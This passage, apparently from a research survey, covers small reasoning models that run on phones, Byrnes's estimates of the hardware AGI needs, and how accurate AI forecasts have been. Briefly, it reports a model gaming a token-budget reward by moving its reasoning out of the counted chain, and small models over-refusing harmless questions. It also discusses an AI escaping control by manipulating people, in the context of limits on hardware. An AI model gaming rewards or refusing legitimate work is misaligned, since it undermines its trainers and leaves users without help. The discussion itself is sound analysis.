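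In the same contests, VibeThinker-3B passed 96% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model in early 2026, passed 87%. But this kind of ability can be narrow. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and a program can mark them, so they closely resemble what VibeThinker-3B practised. Its score is weak evidence of whether it could maintain a large program for a week.

### What long reasoning costs

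A small model can also improve its answers by using more computation at run time. For its best scores, VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to each problem and picks out five important claims in each. It then checks those claims itself and chooses an answer by vote, giving more weight to solutions whose claims pass. This raises its AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1 but uses more than 32 times as many tokens as a single answer.

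Even one answer can be slow to generate on a phone. Xu and colleagues let the model write up to about 64,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. The weights of a 3B model stored at 4 bits limit a flagship phone to about 51 tokens a second, so an answer of that length would take at least 21 minutes.

Much of this reasoning text adds nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues give an example in which their 7B model calculates (26² − 24² − 10)² − 10². It soon finds a correct method, but then keeps rechecking the result in different ways and uses 3,118 tokens. After further training, it uses 810 tokens on the same problem. A phone limited to 22 tokens a second would take 142 seconds to generate the long response and 37 seconds to generate the short one. At 128 KiB per token, the KV cache would shrink from 409 MB to 106 MB.

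The further training was reinforcement learning with a reward for staying within a token budget:

reward = correctness × budget factor

Correctness is scored 1 or 0. The budget factor is 1 for answers well within the budget and falls linearly to 0 for answers well over it. With a budget of 4,000 tokens and a margin of 25%, a correct answer gets the full reward up to 3,000 tokens, half at 4,000 and none beyond 5,000. An early version of the reward counted only the tokens in the chain of thought, and the model learned to end the chain early and continue reasoning in the answer. Bondarenko and colleagues fixed this by counting all the tokens.

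With a maximum of 6,000 tokens per answer, the trained model's answers were 2.4 times shorter on average. The table shows its percentage accuracy on MATH-500 when the software cuts off the reasoning at different limits.

| Token limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 57 | 78 |
| 4,000 | 73 | 85 |
| 6,000 | 83 | 90 |
| 32,000 | 95 | 92 |

The shorter style lowers accuracy by three points when the token limit is high, but raises it by 28 points when the limit is 1,000 tokens, which is closer to what a phone user would wait for. Both models are more accurate with a higher limit, so getting a faster answer on a phone still means accepting lower accuracy.

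Writing several answers in parallel adds less time than writing one longer answer, because the phone loads each weight once and uses it for all the answers, as a data centre does when serving many users. With eight parallel answers and a vote weighted by a small checking module, a 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B rose from 71% to 78% on MATH-500. But each answer needs its own cache. At 128 KiB per token, eight answers of 2,000 tokens each take 2.1 GB, more memory than the phone has left after loading an 8B model.

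Qualcomm has shown its system running on phones. According to The Decoder's *Qualcomm shrinks AI reasoning chains by 2.4x*, compressing the model to 4 bits reduced its accuracy by only about 2%, but reasoning on phones is still largely at the demonstration stage. Assistants that need access to email and photos mostly run in data centres.

### The argument for leaving facts out

The cognitive core rests on an argument that its supporters seldom spell out:

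1. Stored facts take up most of a large model's weights.
2. A model can look up a fact when it needs one.
3. Reasoning doesn't depend on having those facts stored in the weights.
4. So a model without them could be much smaller and reason just as well.

Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They suggest that reasoning with checkable answers relies on a few reusable skills, such as searching for a solution and correcting errors, which compress well. Broad knowledge doesn't compress well because each obscure fact needs its own space.

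VibeThinker-3B's scores support this less clearly than its developers suggest. The model matches DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics and trails it by 12 points on GPQA Diamond, which the developers call knowledge-heavy. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scores 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B on that test. About half the gap may therefore come from VibeThinker-3B's training data rather than from how little a small model can store.

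A much larger comparison comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined thousands of results from a public leaderboard for open-weight models with tests of about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. For each benchmark they estimated q, the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size and date exceed:

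ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α + β·x + φ(t) + δ·g + θ·x·g

Here x is the logarithm of the parameter count and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The switch g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones, so θ measures how much the effect of size has changed. The other letters are fitted constants.

For a 13B model, the estimated score on the hardest level of MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size still limits knowledge. They also found that models fresh from pretraining come close to the best later scores on MMLU-Pro but fall far short on MATH. This suggests that later training stages, where distillation and reinforcement learning usually happen, teach a model to reason without adding much knowledge.

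Among late models, size still matters for mathematics, and its fitted effect is larger on MATH (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the fit uses the natural logarithm of parameter count, doubling the parameters multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.69 on MATH and 1.39 on MMLU-Pro. But a model that already scores 94% on MATH has few points left to gain. Going from 13 to 130 billion parameters would raise the MATH score to 99% and the MMLU-Pro score to 76%. The gap between small and large models might be wide again on a harder mathematics test.

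The MMLU-Pro figure may also be too low. The study estimates that the best attainable GPQA score is 42% for models trained with 10²⁴ operations, somewhat more than an 8B model needs for 15 trillion tokens. Qwen3.5-4B and VibeThinker-3B score 76% and 70% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions, when they can reason at length. The leaderboard's testing method probably understates what small reasoning models can do on GPQA, and it may do the same on MMLU-Pro.

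### Do facts take up the space?

The claim that facts fill most of the weights is hard to test directly. If a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, as one of the earlier storage experiments suggests, English Wikipedia and textbooks would fill at most about a quarter of a 27B model. The rest could hold more obscure facts, the junk Karpathy describes, or skills the model needs for reasoning.

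Another test is whether a model reasons better when it has fewer facts to memorise. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained models to search from the beginning of pretraining, so that the models could often read a fact in a search result instead of having to remember it. Without search, the models were worse at answering factual questions, but they showed no consistent improvement in reasoning over ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. These models have at most 3.3 billion parameters and are weak at reasoning, so an improvement could still appear in stronger ones.

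Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that reasoning doesn't need a huge store of facts. Their small looped model, HRM-Text, did well in mathematics after training on just 40 billion unique tokens, only a fraction of which came from sources meant to teach knowledge. Its MMLU score shows that it still picked up a fair amount of knowledge.

### Does reasoning need examples and abstractions?

Goedecke doubts that anyone can cleanly separate reasoning from factual knowledge. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete cases and only later apply it more widely. If a model's skill also depends on the cases it learned from, removing those cases could remove the skill. He also points to Anthropic's research on what happens inside models, which found that larger models form broader concepts. Given a question about dogs, a small model may use only a "dog" pattern, while a large one also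 has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such concepts and they take many parameters, a small model couldn't reason as well, no matter how few facts it stored.

The boundary between knowledge and reasoning is also blurred. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats them as ends of a continuum, because most tasks involve both recalling information and working something out from it. An AI assistant for doctors could look up whether two drugs interact, but only if the model already contains enough knowledge to identify a possible interaction.

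Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a more precise account of what small models miss. They studied models that learn several tasks at once. In their simplified version, a task consists of features, and a feature's value to the model is

value = how often the task appears × how much the feature helps with it

A model with room for N features keeps the N most valuable. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%, and each task has features with benefits of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains.

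A larger model can fit the common task with capacity left over. Once it has learned that task well, the common examples barely change its weights, so they stop erasing what it learned from the rare ones. Huang and colleagues added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

This puts a small model trained on ordinary web text at a disadvantage, because difficult reasoning is rare there. But it supports Karpathy's plan to filter the data. If the rare task made up half the data in the example above, the same small model would keep two features for each task. Huang and colleagues also stress that a small model can often represent a solution that it failed to learn, and developers may be able to teach it later. VibeThinker-3B looks like an example, because it learned hard mathematics from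 training data that concentrated on it.

Developers have to choose what to train a small model on. They can collect a million mathematics problems, but they can't list every rare skill a personal assistant will need.

### What small models gain from search

Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment also shows how much search can add. They had GLM-5.2 mark the places in 10,000 Wikipedia articles where a search would help and write a query for each. They trained a smaller model to do the same and used it to add queries to far more text. The search results came from an index of 134 million web documents. The new models were trained to predict the original text and the queries but not the search results, so training did not reward memorising the results.

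With search, a model with 400 million parameters beat SmolLM3-3B without search on the average of eight sets of factual questions. That is useful when memory is limited, though SmolLM3-3B could have searched too. In a fairer comparison, where the ordinary model also got search results, a 1.4B model trained to search matched or beat an ordinary 3.3B model. That difference in size equals about four months of progress at the Densing Law's rate.

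The absolute scores were low. Using the local index, one version with 360 million parameters answered 12% of simple factual questions and 6% of those that required combining several facts. An ordinary model of that size without search answered 3% of the simple questions and almost none of the others. The special training also mattered less as models grew. At 3.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model did better than the specially trained one when both got the same queries from a stronger model.

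A model that relies on search also inherits the errors in what it finds. The researchers inserted false facts into some search results, such as a wrong birth year for Einstein, and the models trained to search followed them more readily than ordinary models did. A cognitive core should trust search results over its own memory when that memory is out of date, but doing so makes it easier to mislead.

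*Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a model to copy facts from an external store instead of memorising them. It reports better factual precision than ordinary models, with no loss in language understanding. This supports keeping facts outside the model, but language understanding is an easier test than reasoning through a long problem.

Real research takes many searches, each depending on what the model has already found. GAIA tests assistants on questions that require tools, and BrowseComp tests them on finding facts that take persistent browsing. *LiteResearcher* (2026) and *RE-TRAC* (2026) each describe a 4-billion-parameter model trained for such work, and *SearchArt* (2026) lists recent scores for large models. Because the setups differ, small differences between scores in the table are unreliable.

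| Model | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B | 71.3 | 27.5 |
| RE-TRAC-4B | 70.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.2 | 24.1 |
| o3 | 70.5 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | Not listed | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not listed | 84.4 |

On GAIA, the small models match large models from 2025. On BrowseComp, they beat one of those large models, but GPT-5.5 finds almost three times as many answers as they do. *LiteResearcher* attributes this gap partly to the length of the text. A question often requires reading more than 20 pages, which can fill the model's 128,000-token context window. The model's score drops to 20% without a way to summarise earlier steps.

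A window that size would also take too much memory for a phone. At 128 KiB per token, the cache takes 17 GB, more than eight times the 2 GB that the model's weights need at 4 bits. Storing the cache at about 3 bits per number would reduce it to 3.4 GB. So moving facts out of the weights saves memory only if the model doesn't have to read too many of them back in.

Less suitable small models do far worse. In *CAFE* (2026), an older 7B Qwen model's score rose from 4.4% to only 7.7% on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. *SearchArt* reports 70% for GPT-5 on that version. *CAFE* required an exact match with the expected answer, which may exaggerate the gap.

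### Can a small model tell when to search?

Most of these tests don't require the model to decide whether it needs to search. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, began every answer with the marker that starts a search. A cognitive core would have to decide this itself or search every time, which is slow and fills the cache.

Size is a poor guide to whether a model will admit that it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger models know more facts but don't consistently make up fewer answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the people, places and things in the test. Llama made something up in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, mainly because Llama more often admitted that it didn't know. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Qwen 3 models generally got better at declining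 to answer as they grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B version was much worse.

Training makes a bigger difference. On invented medical terms in *PhantomBench*, Gemma 3 4B gave a made-up answer 90% of the time, compared with 47% for a version of the same size trained on medical data. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for declining questions beyond their knowledge. This cut made-up answers by 39% for a Llama 3.1 model and 20% for a Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy rose slightly. *KARL* also describes how such training can go wrong by teaching a model to decline everything. *Know2Guess* (2026) found similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused 67% of questions under one prompt, including harmless ones.

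A model has to act on a gap in its knowledge as well as recognise it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 questions about very recent news and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small, whose weights anyone can download, used search on only 20% of the news questions. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. For many of the news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" even though it had a search tool.

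The comparison isn't quite fair to Mistral Small. Its instructions limited searches to current information or obscure facts, but a coding error left that limit out of GPT-5 mini's instructions. The models that searched well also relied partly on clues such as the word "recent" or the mention of a year. Their scores for searching when needed fell by about a third on questions without such clues.

*Evolve* (2026) avoids the problem by sending every factual question to an external store, because its designers consider small models unreliable judges of what they know. A model with 2 to 7 billion parameters sorts each query by type. This approach could work for plain questions, but not when the need for a fact arises halfway through a chain of thought. The training results suggest that small models can learn to judge what they know, but the wide spread among the phone models in Artificial Analysis's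 tests suggests that many developers haven't taught this well.

### What needing a teacher does to the date

Most of these small models learned from larger ones. VibeThinker-3B and Qualcomm's models were trained on stronger models' solutions, and RE-TRAC-4B on about 104,000 examples of searches by GLM-4.7, a large open-weight model. Reinforcement learning can improve on what a small model learns this way, but only on problems it already solves some of the time. New abilities will therefore usually appear in large models before small ones.

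For the forecasts with fixed targets, this barely changes the date. Osman's target, GLM-5.2, is already available as a teacher. Jin and Pateder's target is Fable 5, whose owner can withhold its chains of thought, so other developers may have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model to use as a teacher. If open-weight models lag by four months on public benchmarks or up to ten on private ones, that model would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Jin's deadline at the end of 2027 would then leave 8 to 14 months to distil it into a model that runs on a gaming PC.

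A company that trains both models can shorten the wait further, as DeepSeek did by releasing R1 and its small versions together. The teacher doesn't have to be the largest model available, since Qualcomm got its best mathematics results from solutions by a 32B model. But no existing model could teach Altman's tiny model superhuman reasoning. Unless small models can learn it through practice alone, someone has to build a large model with that ability first.

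Long autonomous work will probably be the hardest skill to teach a small model. A teacher model can solve a mathematics problem in minutes, and a program can check the answer at once. If each example were a five-hour project, 104,000 of them would take 59 years of running time. A company could spread that work over hundreds of copies of the teacher, but it would also need a reliable way to tell which projects had succeeded.

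## Arguments about the least memory that human-level intelligence needs

The forecasts so far extrapolate how fast existing models will shrink. A different argument starts from the human brain. If the brain does only a modest amount of computing and stores little information, a modest computer could in principle match it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, concludes that a gaming PC would probably be enough.

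Steven Byrnes studies how a future AI might work like the brain. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He asks what hardware such a system would need about three years after people had learned to build it, when they had had time to make it efficient. He gives two probabilities:

- 75% that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed or faster
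- 85% that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better

Neither figure is the chance that such a system will exist by 2033, because Byrnes assumes that someone has already invented it.

### How much the brain computes

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit. Whatever the brain uses must be enough, but a better design might need less. He begins with a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One of its methods counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons:

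operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Carlsmith allows for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals a second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes argues for the low end of the ranges for synapses and operations per signal, and takes 10¹⁴ operations a second as a cautious upper limit. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, which would take about twelve of these cards, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

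Byrnes suspects that even 10¹⁴ is far too high, because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever method they carry out. He compares it to emulating an old games console. One programmer needed a 3 GHz PC to reproduce the Super Nintendo exactly, while less faithful emulators ran the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that running the brain's method directly might lower the figure by a factor of 100, but says he isn't offering a justification for that number.

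### From 100 trillion synapses to 12.5 GB

Byrnes's memory estimate is more surprising. He gets it by comparing people with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes guesses that compression could bring it down to 100 GB with little loss.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as any person about things like grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's share would then take about 1 GB, or roughly 10 billion bits.
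3. From brain scans and studies of brain injuries, he estimates that this kind of knowledge fills at least 10% or so of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.
4. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole of it holds at most about 100 billion bits.

That is 12.5 GB, which Byrnes rounds to 10 GB. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would add up to 10 GB, and this rate already seems too high to him.

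The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the estimate implies that it uses a thousand synapses for every bit. Byrnes gives two possible reasons. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn for itself how to detect edges, while a computer can learn this once and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations in addition to storing information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

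The second step has the least support, because nobody has measured how much of this information GPT-3 holds compared with a person. If GPT-3 holds only ten times as much, the same method gives about 100 GB, and if it holds no more than a person, about 1,000 GB.

At 12.5 GB, the knowledge would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, but not in the 6 GB that a phone app can use. The card can move about 1,000 GB a second, enough to read all the knowledge 80 times. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading all of it so often. People often fail to see that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend gives them a hint, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until a related thought triggers them.

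### What Byrnes corrected

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the books alone would take about 3 GB with good compression, and possibly much more. He raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB but left both probabilities unchanged, saying he had already allowed for such errors.

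The change matters more for memory than his unchanged odds suggest, because 100 GB doesn't fit on an RTX 4090 or even on the 32 GB RTX 5090. A PC could hold 100 GB in main memory, but reading all of it once at 90 GB a second would take more than a second. If the true figure is near the new limit, the PC has to find the few relevant memories without reading the rest. Engram's lookup table does something like this for short phrases, but that is far from doing it for everything a person knows.

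Byrnes also admitted confusing the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs. He now thinks that a learner keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Most of these ideas could be removed from a finished model, which would explain why compressing a large trained model works better than training a small one. But Byrnes thinks an AGI must keep learning while it works. He guesses that the extra ideas matter less than 1% of the time and that researchers will find ways to manage them.

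### Synapses, sparsity and graphics cards

If Byrnes is wrong to discount synapses, the memory requirement rises about a thousandfold. He lists this possibility among his doubts and says it would mean 10 to 100 TB. One commenter on his post estimates 68 TB, assuming 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection. That is more than the combined memory of 2,000 RTX 5090 cards.

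Another commenter objects that Byrnes assumes, rather than shows, that a language model from 2022 has all the capacity that human-level language requires. Byrnes responds by asking what the missing thousands of gigabytes would contain. He believes that models that recognise speech, interpret images or control robots reasonably well can each shrink to less than 1 GB. His question is fair, but von Neumann could do much more than such models can, and nobody knows how much more memory that would take.

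Another objection is that graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas most pairs of neurons in the brain aren't connected. A commenter estimates that a card imitating the brain's network would mostly multiply by zero and would need 10¹⁷ operations a second instead of 10¹⁴. Memory bandwidth would also be a problem, because at about one byte per operation, even 10¹⁴ operations a second would require a hundred RTX 4090s to supply the data.

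The same commenter points out that reducing the computation a program needs usually increases the memory it needs, and vice versa. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's argument, because he bases his computing figure on the brain and his memory figure on a compressed language model. Each figure may be achievable separately even if no single program can achieve both.

Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is compact and doesn't seem to need extra computation as a result. He estimates that the brain's language areas perform about 3 × 10¹² operations in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time he allows for a thought. He puts one step of GPT-3, including learning from it, at 3 × 10¹¹ operations, a tenth as many, but this is too low. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 10¹², so GPT-3's advantage is only threefold, and it disappears if a thought takes more than three tokens. Byrnes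 also says that programmers wouldn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Writing a different kind of program would avoid the mismatch with graphics cards, but someone would have to work out what to write.

### Claims about even smaller machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, thinks that much less hardware would be enough. In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed "AGI on a home computer from 1995".

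Byrnes looked for a written argument behind these claims and found none. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for the world people live in. His own original estimate was almost 800 times larger. Someone else had objected that handling live video takes a few operations for every pixel of every frame, and that this alone is more than the chip can do.

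Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, said in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. As a rough check, Byrnes compared a honey bee, which has about a billion synapses, with a chess program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he thinks needs fewer than 50 million parameters. Christiano also suggested that an intelligence no greater than a crow's might outdo people at science if it were designed for it.

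Chess shows that a task can seem to need a whole human mind when it doesn't. But the rules of chess fit on a page, while a scientist has to know a great deal about the world before starting. Christiano said that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better. He called a scientist with a crow-sized brain conceivable, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

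### What forecasters think

In January 2023, Byrnes cited a median forecast from 108 people on the website Metaculus that a human-level AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after its first demonstration. He called this at least 3,000 times too high.

The question is almost certainly Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019). By autumn 2025 it had 126 forecasters and a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷, which is about half the earlier figure but more than 1,900 times the computing power of an RTX 4090. The middle half of the forecast runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹, a factor of about 150,000. An RTX 4090 falls below that range, so the forecasters give less than a 25% chance that one card has enough computing power, while Byrnes gives 75%.

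They may not be answering the same question. According to a summary of Aguirre (2019), *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* counts both a complete simulation of a brain and an AI that passes a strong version of the Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation. A simulation would probably use much more computing power than an efficient program. Byrnes suspects that a huge language model could pass such a Turing test without being able to do von Neumann's work. The question isn't about memory, so an answer to it wouldn't show whether the system would fit on a laptop.

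### Ranking computers by danger

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, LessWrong user jrincayc asks which computers are too small for a dangerous AGI and ranks five machines.

| Machine | Memory | Operations per second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
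| IBM Watson | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The argument that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, could not run an AI capable of escaping human control rests mainly on vocabulary. To escape, an AI would have to manipulate people, the physical world or other computers. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and a typical person knows about 20,000 words. A list of just 10,000 English words, without definitions, takes 75,880 bytes, more than the machine's 65,536 bytes of memory. The machine also could not simulate much of the physical world, since storing the start and end states of a cube of only 1,000 particles takes 72,000 bytes.

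Compression would make the word list fit, as the post concedes, but would leave little room for the words' meanings. The post extends the argument to 512 KiB. Language programs usually represent each word by at least 100 numbers, so at one byte per number, 512 KiB holds only about 5,000 words. The argument is weaker for attacks on other computers, since computer viruses have spread for decades without understanding language.

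The only evidence that the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, couldn't run an AGI is that nobody has made one that runs on a computer that weak. Programmers have had ordinary desktops as powerful as the Cray-1 since at least the late 1990s, but they could have missed a program that would work.

The author is unsure where the Raspberry Pi belongs in the ranking. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had about two million times as much memory as the Cray-1, and every phone, laptop and gaming card in the forecasts falls between the two. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether any of them has enough memory. A later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, leaves an even wider gap, from 2 MiB, which it describes as very likely to be safe, to an upper limit of about a petabyte, enough to simulate a whole brain.

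Small reasoning models such as LFM2.5-2.6B now fit in 4 GiB, but their weakness at long tasks leaves the Raspberry Pi's place unsettled.

### Why the answer matters for controls on hardware

Byrnes and jrincayc both care about these numbers because governments might try to prevent a dangerous AGI by controlling computers. Inspectors can look for large data centres if an AGI needs thousands of specialised chips, but Byrnes thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could stop people from running one that needs a single gaming PC. He says 130,000 RTX 4090s had already been sold by early 2023.

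In his later essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming card could also train an AGI from scratch. In that case, he expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could do it, so knowing the location of every big data centre would help only slightly. His cautious computing figure doesn't quite support this guess. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, 20 years of human experience come to about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take 24 years on an RTX 4090. With the 100-fold saving he guesses, it would take about three months.

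jrincayc would stop making powerful chips and gradually remove existing ones from use. Because people can connect small computers into a large one, the legal limit would have to be at least a thousand times below the level believed to be dangerous. A limit that strict would cover most of the computers people own.

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), also by jrincayc, discusses a proposal from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The proposal suggests a threshold of 15,840 trillion operations a second, about 160 times what Byrnes thinks an AGI needs. jrincayc suspects that MIRI chose this threshold to prevent superintelligence, which may need more hardware than human-level AGI.

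The post also warns that a limit could rule out AGIs that avoid harming others while permitting ones that don't care. The first kind probably needs more memory and computing power because it has more to work out. A commenter replies that a randomly created AGI has almost no chance of being ethical, so a higher limit wouldn't help. Neither writer can say how much memory or computing power either kind needs.

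### Possible is different from soon

None of these estimates shows when human-level AI will be built. A proof that human-level intelligence needs at least 10 GB of memory would rule out machines with less, but it wouldn't show that anyone will write such a program for a larger machine by 2029, or ever. Similarly, an upper limit can show that a 32 GB card is big enough without showing how to write the program.

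The people who make these claims mostly accept this. Yudkowsky didn't know whether reaching AGI on a 1995 computer would take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes's biggest worry about his own estimate is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away and adds "who knows really".

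Byrnes also believes that large language models will never become AGI, and that AGI will require a kind of AI nobody has discovered yet. His argument therefore gives little support to Osman, Jin and Pateder, who all expect language models to keep shrinking. A 12.5 GB language model might not be able to do von Neumann's work even if some other 12.5 GB program could. Byrnes thinks the missing method is fairly simple, because the plan for the brain has to fit in the human genome. But simple ideas can take a long time to find, and he compares the search to unsolved problems in mathematics.

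Forecasters have wrongly assumed before that human-level AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Moore's Law*, a page in an online guide to the blog Astral Codex Ten, computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

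Memory requirements could still indirectly affect when AGI arrives. Byrnes notes that people run many more experiments on small computers than on giant clusters. If the missing method works on cheap hardware, a university group or a start-up could find it, which makes an early discovery more likely than if every attempt needed a data centre. But jrincayc is fairly sure that the computers of 2010 could have run an AGI. If so, people have had enough hardware for 16 years without finding the program.

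## How confident and how accurate short-range predictions have been

People have predicted dates for AI milestones since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters looking a few years ahead have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, while those who predicted human-level AI have more often expected it too soon. Both records are relevant to the small-model forecasts for 2027 to 2029, because those forecasts extend benchmark trends but many readers will take them as promises of a capable assistant.

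### Confidence, accuracy and the Brier score

A forecaster's confidence is the probability she states, and her accuracy is how well her forecasts match what happens. Calibration compares the two over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen.

Suppose she makes ten predictions at 90% and six come true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

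Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ(p − o)²

Each of the six correct predictions adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her score is

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

A forecaster who gives every prediction 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.33, where lower is better. She would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, and 0.24 by answering 60%. The difference of 0.09 between 0.33 and 0.24 is the penalty for her overconfidence, (0.9 − 0.6)².

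If ten independent predictions each had a 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer would do so only 1.3% of the time, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result. But AI forecasts are rarely independent. One new training method can raise scores on ten benchmarks at once, so ten wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. One who gave all ten events a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated here without being able to say which six to expect.

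Forecasters give a range when they predict a number or a date. Nine out of ten results should fall inside their 90% ranges. A result at the 41st percentile of a forecast is unremarkable, but if several results land above the 95th percentile, the forecaster's ranges were too narrow or centred too low.

Osman, Jin and Pateder gave dates without probabilities, so people will only be able to record whether each was right, not calculate a Brier score.

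### Human-level AI in about twenty years

Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would pass as human in about 30% of typed conversations. By 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach was presenting AI as imminent. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database that went back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

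The predictions of when human-level AI would arrive disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Forecasters most often chose a date 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those failed predictions had been made about as far in advance as the ones still open. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just before they die. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

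The paper's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the pair misread a column recording how a person had reached a prediction, and thought it showed whether the person was an expert. As a result, people including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were counted as both experts and amateurs.

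After Armstrong re-sorted the data, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. The corrected data still show a tendency to predict that range, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers.

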